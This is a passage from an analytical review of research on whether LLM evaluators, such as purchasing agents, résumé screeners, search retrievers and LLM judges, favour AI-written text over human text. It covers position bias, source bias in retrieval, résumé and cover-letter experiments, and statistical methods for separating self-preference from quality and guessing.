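| GPT-4 | 57% | 47% | 73% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 54% | 54% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 55% | 49% |

The table shows how often each model chose the first option, which is higher than $s$. A model that chooses purely on content also takes the first option half the time when both orders appear, so the measured rate is $s + (1-s)/2$. The model in the example would score 90%, well above anything in the table. GPT-4's 73% on films corresponds to an $s$ of about 47%. If a selector with the same $s$ picked AI text 70% of the time overall, the average for GPT-4's film summaries, it would pick AI text in about 88% of the choices it made on content.

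Whether 58% or 90% better describes the model's preference in the example depends on why it picks the first option. If this habit overrides a preference the model would otherwise act on, 90% is the better description. If the model picks by position only when it has no preference between the two texts, 58% is better. Swapping the order cannot distinguish these cases, because the model picks the first option both times in both. For a seller whose listing appears in random order, 58% is the rate that affects sales.

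Position bias also varies more between runs than a single figure per model suggests. Żatuchin examined 27 runs whose public data include the position of each option, and the share of choices going to the first option ranged from 11% to 92%. In the median run, position decided 40% of the items. Dropping those items changed the share of choices going to the AI version by about 15 percentage points on average, and by 42 in one run. GPT-3.5 judged the same film summaries twice on one day and chose the first option 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. An auditor therefore needs to record the position of every option in every trial, and can't rely on a rate measured once.

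### Newer models

Current agents run on much newer models than these five, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages from them. The closest recent evidence is about scientific papers.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite 60 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, without human help. AI reviewers built on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average than the originals, which had averaged 7.3 from the GPT reviewer and 6.1 from Claude. Baumann and colleagues attribute the increase to style, since the rewriting was meant to leave the science unchanged. However, the rewriting model had also seen an AI review of the original paper, so some of the increase may come from addressing the reviewer's complaints, which a human author would also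 try to do.

The difference is larger for whole papers written by AI. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) matched 100 human ICLR papers with papers that an AI research agent wrote on the same topics. With GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro as reviewers, the AI papers' win rates were 14 to 28 points higher than the human papers'. In a blind check on 15 pairs, human judges favored the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. As with products, people and LLMs had opposite preferences, but the papers in a pair do not report the same research. The research agent predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. Perhaps the human judges were reacting to weak science and the AI reviewers missed it.

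Some tasks produce no clear preference. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, models that saw no authorship labels chose the AI text between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) had an LLM judge how relevant documents were to a search query and found no strong bias toward AI-rewritten versions, even though the rewriting model and the judge came from the same family. That test covered only one combination of writer and judge. However, style may matter less when judging relevance, which is a more definite task than choosing between two identical products.

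None of these four studies repeats the product experiment, so the strongest result in Laurito and colleagues' article is still based on models from 2023 and 2024. The newer evidence shows that the size of the preference depends heavily on the task, so an auditor should test an agent on the decision it will actually make.

### Search systems that rank AI text higher

A purchasing agent often has to search before it chooses, so a bias in the search software can exclude a human-written offer before the agent compares offers. Many search systems use a neural retriever, a model that turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how well their numbers match the query's. Several studies since 2024 have found that such retrievers rank an LLM's rewrite of a passage above the human original, which researchers call source bias.

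The cause seems to be a particular kind of training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) first reproduced the earlier result with four retrievers trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages marked as relevant. It then tested one of them, Contriever, as it was before this training. On a set of queries about scientific claims, the earlier version ranked a relevant human passage first for 27.7% of queries and a relevant AI rewrite first for 22.7%. After the training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Results on a set of general questions reversed in the same way.

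Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern in a wider test of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages marked as relevant leaned toward AI text on every dataset, although some differences were small enough to be chance. The other eight gave mixed results. One of them, SimCSE, favored human text on 13 of the 14 datasets, but after Huang and colleagues trained it on MS MARCO, it favored AI text on 13 and neither on the other. AI passages in these datasets are often shorter than the human ones, but lengthening them did not reverse the preference.

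One proposed explanation for why retrievers favor AI text starts with their training data. Passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and to use slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection, and AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to reward these features will favor AI text even when both versions answer the query equally well. This is close to statistical discrimination, because the retriever learns an association from one set of documents and applies it to another where it is no longer informative.

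Predictable wording probably explains only a small part of retrievers' preference for AI-written text. Among the five retrievers trained for relevance, Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between a passage's score and its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its words are to a language model. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retriever's own internal representations and found that it agreed with relevance little better than chance. The retrievers must also be using other features that AI text shares with passages marked as relevant.

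Because the preference comes from training, developers can reduce it. Huang and colleagues did so by choosing irrelevant training examples that resembled the relevant ones in style, and also by removing the part of a trained retriever's numbers that tracks these features. An LLM that chooses between two advertisements has had different training, so the explanation and the remedy may not apply to it. The preference also does not extend to all search software. Older keyword-matching systems vary in which kind of text they rank higher, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

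Counting AI-written pages in search results cannot replace these paired comparisons, because the count also depends on how many of the suitable pages are AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used detection software to classify the pages that AI search engines cite, and labeled 27.8% of Microsoft Copilot's citations as AI-generated. Copilot would have favored human-written pages if 40% of the suitable pages were AI-written, but AI-written pages if only 15% were.

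## Experiments with résumés and cover letters

A job application lists employers, dates and certificates that better prose cannot change, whereas an AI shopping agent may know little about a kettle beyond its description. Two large hiring experiments give very different impressions of how much the prose still matters. Xu and colleagues found that leading LLMs chose a résumé with a summary they had written over the same résumé with the applicant's summary more than 80% of the time. Pagan and colleagues found that when evaluators could read the whole CV, cover letters by the most favored writer model scored only 0.12 points above average on a ten-point scale. Both findings can be right because the experiments measure different things, and only Xu and colleagues compared AI writing with human writing.

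### A new summary in an old résumé

The résumés came from LiveCareer, a résumé-building website, and covered 24 occupations. Only the opening summary differed within each pair, so the LLM could not invent a job or embellish the list of duties. Its summary had to be 30 to 80 words long.

Each of nine models then compared its own version with the applicant's. It received the two versions in random order and had to answer "A" or "B". In effect, the model compared two summaries. The prompt listed relevance, skills and experience as factors to consider but did not specify a job.

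The six larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, chose their own version more than 96% of the time. The smallest, a LLaMA model with one billion parameters, showed no clear preference.

Some of the human summaries were easy to beat. A quarter had 32 words or fewer, the shortest had three and the longest had 1,216. GPT-4o-mini's summaries all had 49 to 79 words. In one published example, the applicant asks for a customer service position that would suit a "friendly and outgoing attitude", while GPT-4-turbo's summary for the same person mentions a degree, two languages and experience in education and healthcare. A recruiter with no bias for or against AI would probably choose GPT-4-turbo's summary.

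### What a bias of 82% means

Xu and colleagues adapted two measures from research on algorithmic fairness. Statistical parity compares how often the evaluator chooses each kind of text:

$$P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{own}) - P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{human})$$

The evaluator must choose one text from each pair, so if it chooses its own with probability $p$, the measure equals $p - (1-p)$, or $2p - 1$. A model that chooses its own text 96% of the time has a bias of 92%.

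This counts every choice of the AI text as bias, even when the AI text is better. The other measure, equal opportunity, considers only the better text in each pair:

$$P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{own, better}) - P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{human, better})$$

An evaluator that picks the better text scores zero, no matter how often that text is its own. To decide which text was better, Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Three people judged each of six comparisons, and each person judged 30 pairs of texts. Three of the comparisons were between an LLM and a human, and the other three were between two LLMs.

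GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B all scored 100% against human text, so they chose their own summaries even in the pairs where the annotators preferred the applicant's. But those pairs are only some of the 30, so each 100% is based on few choices. Also, the annotators picked the summary that better represented the original résumé, while the LLMs picked the stronger candidate. A modest summary can represent a career faithfully and still make a weaker case for an interview.

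The figures that other researchers usually quote come from a third method, a conditional logit, which is a regression for choices within pairs. For one pair, it amounts to

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_1 + \beta_2 \cdot \text{(differences in measured text features)}$$

where $p$ is again the chance that the evaluator chooses its own summary. The features include length, pronoun use, emotional tone and the summary's overlap with the rest of the résumé. If two summaries match on all of them, only $\beta_1$ remains. For GPT-4o, one set of estimates gives $\beta_1 = 2.305$, which makes $p$ about 91%. Xu and colleagues then subtract the 9% chance of choosing the human's summary and report a bias of 82%.

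Pagan and colleagues mistake that 82% for the share of choices when they write that Xu and colleagues' evaluators favored their own résumés "67–82% of the time". This makes the preference look weaker than it was.

The range has also changed between versions of the paper:

| Version | Reported bias | Share of choices this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Conference version, October 2025 | 68% to 92% | 84% to 96% |
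| Later revision | 68% to 88% | 84% to 94% |
| June 2026 revision | 67% to 82% | 83% to 91% |

Xu and colleagues called the figures "self-preference rates" in the conference version, which encourages the misreading. The first row of the table assumes that they used the same measure then as they did later.

One comparison between two LLMs changed more. An earlier revision reported that LLaMA had an equal-opportunity bias of 12.9% toward its own summaries over GPT-4o's, with a 95% interval from 12.4% to 13.4%. Thirty pairs are too few to justify an interval that narrow. In the June 2026 revision, the interval runs from −21.9% to 47.3%, so the data are compatible with no bias.

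Xu and colleagues describe the regression as controlling for quality. That seems too generous, because two summaries can match in length, tone and number of pronouns while one mentions a second language and the other an outgoing attitude. The adjustment also removes part of what an applicant gains from AI, since an LLM changes the tone and length of a summary among other things. The unadjusted figure of more than 96% is more relevant to an applicant who wants to know how their actual application would fare.

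### New facts or better wording

In a further test, Xu and colleagues told the LLMs to reword the applicant's own summary without adding or dropping any claims, instead of writing a new one from the résumé. This is closer to how a cautious applicant might use AI, and it removes most of the advantage of mentioning a degree the applicant forgot to include.

The table converts the published coefficients into shares of choices, adjusted for text features.

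| Evaluator and writer | Chooses its own new summary | Chooses its own rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 74% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 89% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 83% | 82% |

For GPT-4o and Qwen, much of the original preference disappears, so that part was probably a response to the content of the new summaries. For the other models, wording seems to explain most of the preference. A preference of 73% to 84% for reworded text is still large, and I consider it the study's best evidence of a preference for AI-written text.

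The rewording was not always neutral. One applicant was motivated to "maintain customer satisfaction", and a small LLaMA model rewrote this as a record of driving customer satisfaction.

The comparisons between two LLMs show little sign that the evaluators favored their own text. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own new summaries over GPT-4o's 64% of the time, but GPT-4o also chose DeepSeek's over its own 69% of the time, so both models apparently judged DeepSeek's summaries to be better. GPT-4o and LLaMA each favored their own summaries over the other's in the raw counts, but neither preference was significant after the adjustment for text features.

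The results for the reworded summaries were similar. All three evaluators, including GPT-4o, chose GPT-4o's rewording least often. DeepSeek and LLaMA each chose their own rewording over the other's, but only 54% and 53% of the time, respectively. A shared standard cannot explain this, because both would then have favored the same model's rewording.

### Simulated shortlists

To estimate how the preference would affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated a shortlist. They drew five people from one occupation, pooled the human and AI versions of each person's summary, and had an LLM pick four of the ten. An evaluator with no preference would pick two of each on average. They repeated this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B as evaluators.

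Averaged over the three models, candidates with AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automobiles.

If "more likely" means a ratio, AI summaries took between 2.2 and 2.5 of the four shortlist places. If it means a difference between the two groups' shares of the shortlist, as in the paper's other measures, they took between 2.5 and 3.2. The occupations rank in the same order either way, but the difference would matter to an applicant.

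The simulation probably overstates the effect of wording. The evaluator read only the summaries, and the AI summaries drew on work histories that the evaluator was not shown. An applicant who left a degree out of the summary so seemed not to have one, whereas a real screening system would find it further down the résumé. The content the evaluator read therefore varied, although Xu and colleagues argue that it is constant because both summaries belong to the same résumé.

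### Cover letters with and without the CV

Pagan and colleagues tested what happens when the evaluator sees the rest of the application along with the cover letter. They took ten real job advertisements, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, and paired each with 50 real CVs. They used text-similarity software to divide each set of CVs into 25 strong matches and 25 moderate ones. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, 5,500 in all, with instructions to be persuasive without inventing credentials.

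Nine of the eleven models were also evaluators. The other two were small models that can run on a laptop. Each evaluator scored candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone and both together, and repeated every score four times. This produced 18,000 evaluations of CVs alone and 198,000 in each of the other two conditions, for a total of 414,000.

The main measure is how far an evaluator's scores for one writer's letters lie above its average for the same candidates:

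$$\Delta(e,w) = \text{average over jobs and candidates of } \left(s_{e,j,c,w} - \bar{s}_{e,j,c}\right)$$

Here $s_{e,j,c,w}$ is the score that evaluator $e$ gives candidate $c$ for job $j$ with a letter by writer $w$, and $\bar{s}_{e,j,c}$ is the average of that candidate's eleven scores. If an evaluator gives a candidate 6.5 with Gemini's letter and 6.0 on average across all eleven letters, Gemini's gap for that candidate is 0.5. Candidate quality cancels out because each candidate is compared only with themselves.

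When evaluators saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the largest average gap, at +0.45, followed by GPT-4o-mini at +0.44. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the laptop models, had the lowest, at −0.53. When evaluators also saw the CV, the largest gap fell to +0.12. In that condition, strong and moderate candidates differed by an average of 2.12 points, so the most favored writer's advantage was about 6% of that difference.

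GPT-4o-mini's advantage turned into a small disadvantage, −0.05. Its letters echoed the wording of the job advertisement more than any other writer's did. An evaluator needs the CV to check whether the candidate's experience fits, and Pagan and colleagues found that evaluators with access to it rewarded similarity to the CV as strongly as similarity to the advertisement.

This is roughly what statistical discrimination predicts, although the remaining gaps could reflect a taste, or the letters could still contain some useful evidence.

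Adding the CV also changed which evaluators seemed fair. Pagan and colleagues had each evaluator rank the eleven letters for a candidate and measured how far each writer's average rank was from the middle. On letters alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased, with a total distance of 11.2 places across the eleven writers. With the CV, it was the least biased, at 6.3, while DeepSeek V3.2 went from 10.7 to 14.9. An employer who picked a screening model from the letters-only results could have rejected the one that was least biased when CVs were included.

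### Self-preference in the scores

With the CV present, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference. Pagan and colleagues call these gaps self-preference, but other evaluators liked some of the same letters. Subtracting the other eight evaluators' average, which can be worked out from the published averages, leaves less:

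| Model | Gap it gives its own letters | Average gap from the other eight | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly favored itself at all, since the other evaluators scored its letters almost as highly as it did.

### Who loses a place

Even a small difference in scores can change who gets an interview. To measure how often this happens, Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates for each job by an evaluator's scores on their CVs alone and called the top 25 strong. They then gave the strong candidates cover letters by one writer and the rest cover letters by another, and counted how many strong candidates fell out of the top 25.

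Some strong candidates lose their places even when everyone uses the same writer, because scores vary between runs and candidates near the cutoff easily change places. This baseline loss averaged 8.2%, or about two of the 25. In the worst pairing, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the strong candidates' letters and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the others'. The loss was then 7.3 percentage points above the baseline, or another 1.8 people. For individual evaluators, the worst pairings displaced up to 3.2 candidates.

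In the worst case, about four strong candidates lose their places, and roughly half of them would have lost out because of noise anyway. In real applicant pools, it would be rare for every strong candidate to use the weakest tool. The effect would also be smaller if everyone used a hosted model. In head-to-head comparisons of letters for the same candidate, hosted models' average win rates ranged from 47% to 56%, while Llama-3.1-8B's was 36%.

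Even the "strong" candidates averaged only 4.83 out of 10 with a CV and cover letter, well below the 7 that the scoring guide required for a strong match. The scores may be low because nobody in the study had applied for the job. The results might differ for applications closer to an employer's actual standard, a limitation shared by older correspondence experiments with invented applicants.

### Why the two results differ in size

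A forced choice can produce a high bias score from a tiny preference. Suppose an evaluator always rates the AI version 0.1 points higher on a ten-point scale. If it must choose between the two versions, it always picks the AI version, so its bias on Xu and colleagues' measure is 100%. If it instead scores candidates separately and passes everyone with at least 7, the same preference changes the outcome only for candidates who would otherwise score between 6.9 and 7.

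In real screening, employers usually choose among different people, not between two versions of the same person. Differences in experience can easily outweigh a preference about prose. The share of choices favoring one version shows that a preference exists and how consistent it is, but not how much experience it would take to overcome it.

The other likely reason for the difference is that Pagan and colleagues' study included no human writing. The eleven writer models produced letters of similar length and tone. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that, even in a forced choice, a model favors its own writing less when the alternative is by another model rather than a human. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summary over a human's more than 96% of the time, but over LLaMA's 84% of the time and GPT-4o's only 64%.

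Pagan and colleagues therefore describe their displacement figures as almost certainly lower bounds, since applicants who use no AI would face a larger gap. This is plausible, but they cite Xu and colleagues and Laurito and colleagues, whose evaluators made forced choices, mostly with little other information. The CV might shrink the gap between human and AI letters as much as it shrank the gaps between AI letters. Neither study scored human-written letters together with the CV, which would settle the question.

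### What the evaluators respond to

Pagan and colleagues measured twenty features of each letter, including length, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job advertisement, and estimated how much each evaluator rewarded them. On letters alone, similarity to the advertisement mattered most, with readability a distant second. All nine evaluators rewarded it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the least readable letters and scored below average. DeepSeek-R1-8B, which runs on a laptop, lost points because its letters were short.

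They then checked whether the writer's identity mattered beyond these features. In the condition with both a CV and a letter, the text features reached 0.910 on their measure of explained variation, and the writer's identity reached 0.911. They conclude that an unmeasured "fingerprint" of the writer could explain little more.

The near tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because a regression with twenty features and only eleven writers could easily reproduce the differences between writers' averages, whatever caused them. Similarity to the advertisement also reflects content as well as style, since a letter that addresses the employer's requirements will resemble the text that lists them. Still, the result makes it less likely that evaluators were recognizing particular models, and it gives employers something concrete to check.

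### Decisions that change with the formatting

Before attributing a changed decision to AI prose, an auditor needs to know how often other changes that preserve a résumé's facts also change decisions. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictitious candidates for 17 occupations, with known differences in skills and experience. They produced each résumé in five forms: the original bullet points, a wordier version, a version in paragraphs, an AI-polished version and one with the kind of errors software introduces when extracting text from a document. An automatic check rejected versions that changed the facts, and 505 of the 510 passed.

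Six small open models scored each résumé separately. Chen and Xiao then compared the scores of two candidates for the same occupation, first with both résumés in the original form and then with both in one of the other forms. In their main results, changing the form changed the outcome in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with a published breakdown by form, AI polish changed 40.4% of outcomes, paragraph form changed 38.0% and damaged layout changed 47.2%.

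These figures do not show favor toward AI text, because both candidates received the same treatment each time. They also include ties that became narrow leads, so not every change was a reversal. But they show that AI polish disrupted Qwen's judgments no more than a badly extracted document did. An auditor who found a 40% change after AI rewriting, without testing another kind of rewriting for comparison, could easily attribute ordinary instability to AI.

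The models in this test were small and not very good at the task. The best, Llama-3.1-8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs. Pagan and colleagues' larger evaluators were much more consistent when they scored the same file repeatedly, but consistency is easier when the format doesn't change.

### Two attempts to reduce the preference

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they told the evaluator to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the résumé and focus on the content. In the second, they took a majority vote among the evaluator and two small LLaMA models that had little or no preference for their own text. The estimates below start from the higher bias figures in the earlier revision.

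| Evaluator | Bias before | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 84% | 24% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 58% | 34% |

The instruction is easy to add, but its effect varies widely, and GPT-4o would still choose its own summary 74% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition, meaning the model relies less on signs that it wrote the text. Their comparisons make this doubtful, since GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. The instruction may instead have shifted the models' attention from the prose to the facts.

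The vote has a more basic problem. Suppose the two small models decide by tossing coins. If the evaluator votes for the AI summary, that summary wins unless both coins go against it, which has a chance of 3/4. If the evaluator votes for the human summary, the AI summary wins only if both coins favor it, which has a chance of 1/4. An evaluator that chooses the AI summary with probability $p$ therefore produces a panel that chooses it with probability

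$$\tfrac{3}{4}p + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}p$$

and the bias falls from $2p-1$ to $p-\tfrac{1}{2}$, exactly half. The measured reductions were somewhat larger, between 56% and 69%, which could happen if the small models tended to agree with each other and so outvoted the evaluator more often than two coins would.

Coin tosses would also halve the evaluator's preference for better candidates. Xu and colleagues' test cannot detect this loss, because both résumés in a pair describe the same person. Chen and Xiao's results suggest the loss could be serious. In their pairs, LLaMA-3.2-3B, one of the two small models on the panel, scored the stronger candidate higher only 55% of the time, with ties counted as failures.

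## Separating favoritism from better writing and from guesswork

A screening agent may pick the AI-written application 70% of the time for reasons other than favoritism. The AI version may be better written. People who apply with AI may be better candidates on average, which would make the style real evidence about them. The agent may also be unable to judge the applications, and some measures of bias count its guesses as favoritism.

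Most methods for separating favoritism from better writing and from guesswork come from research on LLM judges, which are models that grade AI-written answers. Developers use these judges to rank models and select training data, so a judge that favors its own answers distorts both.

### Why a model might prefer its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. All three favored their own summaries over other models', and favored them most strongly over human ones. They also identified their own summaries better than chance, with GPT-4 correct 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries grew in line with their ability to recognize them.

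This suggests that models favor their own text because they recognize it. But the training taught a model to pick its own summary from a pair, and the model may have kept picking it when asked which summary was better.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed instead that LLMs favor their own text because it is familiar. Compared with human raters, LLMs gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, or predictable wording, whether or not they had written it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so the model would score that text higher even without recognizing it.

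Recognition would help only applicants who happen to use the employer's model, while familiarity could help most of those who use AI.

Neither result rules out that the favored text is better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, controlled for quality by having three uninvolved models vote on which answer was better. If a judge picks its own answer 70% of the time and the panel picks it 60%, only the 10-point difference counts as bias. Another group, led by Wei-Lin Chen, used mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answers.

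### Comparing two evaluators

An auditor can also control for quality without a panel or an answer key, if two models have each written a text and scored both. Here are invented scores for two cover letters:

| | A's letter | B's letter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 7.4 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| Evaluator B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 0.1 |

Both evaluators prefer A's letter, so A's gap of 0.4 is probably not all self-preference. Let $s_{ew}$ be evaluator $e$'s score for writer $w$'s text, and suppose that

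$$s_{ew} = h_e + q_w + \delta_e \cdot [e = w]$$

where $h_e$ is how generous the evaluator is, $q_w$ is the text's quality by a standard that both evaluators share, and $\delta_e$ is the extra that an evaluator gives its own text. The bracket equals 1 when evaluator and writer are the same model and 0 otherwise. A's gap is then $q_A - q_B + \delta_A$, and B's gap is $q_A - q_B - \delta_B$. Subtracting one from the other removes quality and leaves $\delta_A + \delta_B$. Half of that is the average self-preference of the two models:

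$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{AA} - s_{AB}) - (s_{BA} - s_{BB})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.4 - 0.1\right] = 0.15$$

This cross-evaluator contrast gives only the average favoritism of the two models, so it can't show whether, for example, A adds 0.3 points to its own letter and B adds nothing. Identifying the responsible model takes more evaluators, like the nine that Pagan and colleagues used.

Forced choices allow a simpler test. If two models share a standard, the rates at which each picks its own text over the other's must add up to 100%, because every win for one text is a loss for the other. A total above 100% indicates self-preference. In Panickssery and colleagues' study, the total exceeded 100% for every pair of models. When DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o judged each other's new résumé summaries in Xu and colleagues' study, the total was only 95%, which gives no sign of self-preference.

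*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the uncorrected gap can mislead. Judges from four families of open models chose between answers written by models from the same four families. No judge saw its own answers, only those of another model from its family. The uncorrected gap is the difference between how often a judge chooses its own family's answers and how often it chooses those of other families. By this measure, the Qwen judge favored its family by 16 points and the Yi judge did not favor its family at all.

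But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other three gave them 42.1%. Both judges therefore favored their own family by 7.6 points. Across the four families, this corrected effect ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The uncorrected measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers.

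Awuni and colleagues also found support for the familiarity explanation. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in their own family's answers as in other families' answers. Controlling for this in their regression reduced the family effect by 61%, although they do not treat that as proof that familiarity causes the effect.

### People as the other evaluator

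When the choice is between AI-written and human-written text, people have to replace evaluator B. A panel of LLMs isn't a suitable substitute, because models that share a preference for AI prose would rate it as the better writing.

With forced choices, the contrast is the rate at which the LLM picks the AI version minus the rate at which people do. Laurito and colleagues used human raters to make this comparison.

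The subtraction is accurate only if people have no bias of their own. Suppose the two versions are equally good and the LLM picks the AI version 70% of the time. If people pick it 50% of the time, the contrast is 20 points, which is correct. If people dislike prose that sounds like AI and pick it only 35% of the time, the contrast rises to 35 points, and the extra 15 points come from their distaste, not the LLM's bias. If people favor fluent prose as much as the LLM does and also pick the AI version 70% of the time, the contrast is zero and the biased LLM passes the audit.

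Recruiters are better raters than members of the public because they know what the job requires. They could still share an agent's bias toward polished letters, so their agreement with the agent does not prove that it is choosing well.

### Evaluators that cannot tell

The contrast is also misleading when one evaluator cannot judge quality. Suppose A's letter is one point better than B's. Evaluator A scores them 8 and 7, while Evaluator B gives every letter a 7. Neither evaluator favors its own letter, but the contrast is (1 − 0)/2, or 0.5 points of apparent self-preference.

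Something like this probably happened in Chae, Kim and colleagues' *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Ten current models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one. Because the elements were ready-made sentences, no model could be recognized by its writing style.

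GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than other models' selections, and Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher. But most judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and for how strict each judge was, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly everything the same scores. Without them, the estimate fell to 0.003 points.

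The effect disappears only after dropping those two judges or switching to a statistical model that lets self-preference vary between judges. Under that model, the average effect was not significant, but the estimated differences between judges were large, with standard deviations of 0.41 to 0.63 points. Some judges may therefore favor their own selections while others mark them down. The experiment also removed wording entirely, so it provides little evidence about a preference for AI prose.

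*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for guesswork. Earlier studies with quality controls counted a judge's votes for its own answer as harmful self-preference on questions where that answer was worse than another model's. But a judge that could not solve the problem and chose at random would vote for its own answer half the time and look badly biased.

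Their test replaces the judge's answer with an equally inferior answer from a third model. For each question $x$, let $o_J$ be the judge's own answer, $o_K$ the substitute and $o_R$ the better answer that both compete against. If $s_J(x, o, o_R)$ is the probability that judge $J$ picks answer $o$ over the better one, then

$$\text{self-preference} = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \left[s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)\right]$$

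A judge that guesses at random picks the inferior answer 50% of the time in both comparisons, so it scores zero for favoritism. Its lack of skill cancels out because the same judge makes both comparisons.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to data and methods from four earlier studies. The table averages their published results across the judges tested on each task.

| Task | Votes for own inferior answer | Left after the substitute test | Judges with significant self-preference |
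|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | 35% | 11 points | 3 of 3 |
| General knowledge | 49% | 7 points | 7 of 11 |
| Following instructions | 38% | 7 points | 5 of 8 |
| Translation | 32% | 5 points | 3 of 3 |
| Programming | 33% | 4 points | 7 of 11 |
| Mathematics | 39% | 2 points | 2 of 11 |
| Reading comprehension | 33% | −3 points | 1 of 3 |
| News summaries | 48% | −21 points | 0 of 4 |

They attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty. This figure matches the average percentage reduction for the first seven tasks, so it seems to exclude the news summaries, where the judges preferred the substitutes to their own work. Those summaries come from the same two news collections that Panickssery and colleagues used.

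A nontrivial self-preference remained. On general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers 23 points more often than the substitutes, and the largest Qwen2.5 model picked its own 19 points more often. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference than smaller ones.

I think "uncertainty" is too narrow a name for the other 89.6%. The test removes everything that affects the judge's own answer and the substitute equally. That includes guessing, but also a tendency to favor long answers or confident mistakes. It also includes a general preference for AI-written text, because the substitutes came from LLMs too, so an agent that favored all AI text over human text would score zero.

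Reversing the order of the answers can help show whether a judge is guessing at random. If it picks one text with probability $p$ on each independent try, its choice changes with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, 55.4% of decisions changed when the order was reversed, and for the Gemma judge 78.8% did. Both rates exceed 50%, so position must have decided many of those choices.

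Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, allowed for indecision in another way. They paired answers that two separate models had scored as nearly equal in quality, and counted how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders. From this they subtracted how often it picked a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. Of 20 models, eight favored their own answers and nine favored other models'. The differences ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average over all 20 was under 2 points, because the two groups nearly canceled out.

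The paper's baseline accounts for a judge's indecision but, contrary to the paper's claim, not for the judge's tastes. If Claude marks down its own answers for some feature, it may mark down anyone's answers for the same feature. Checking this would require seeing how the other 19 judges rated Claude's answers.

### From test questions to résumés

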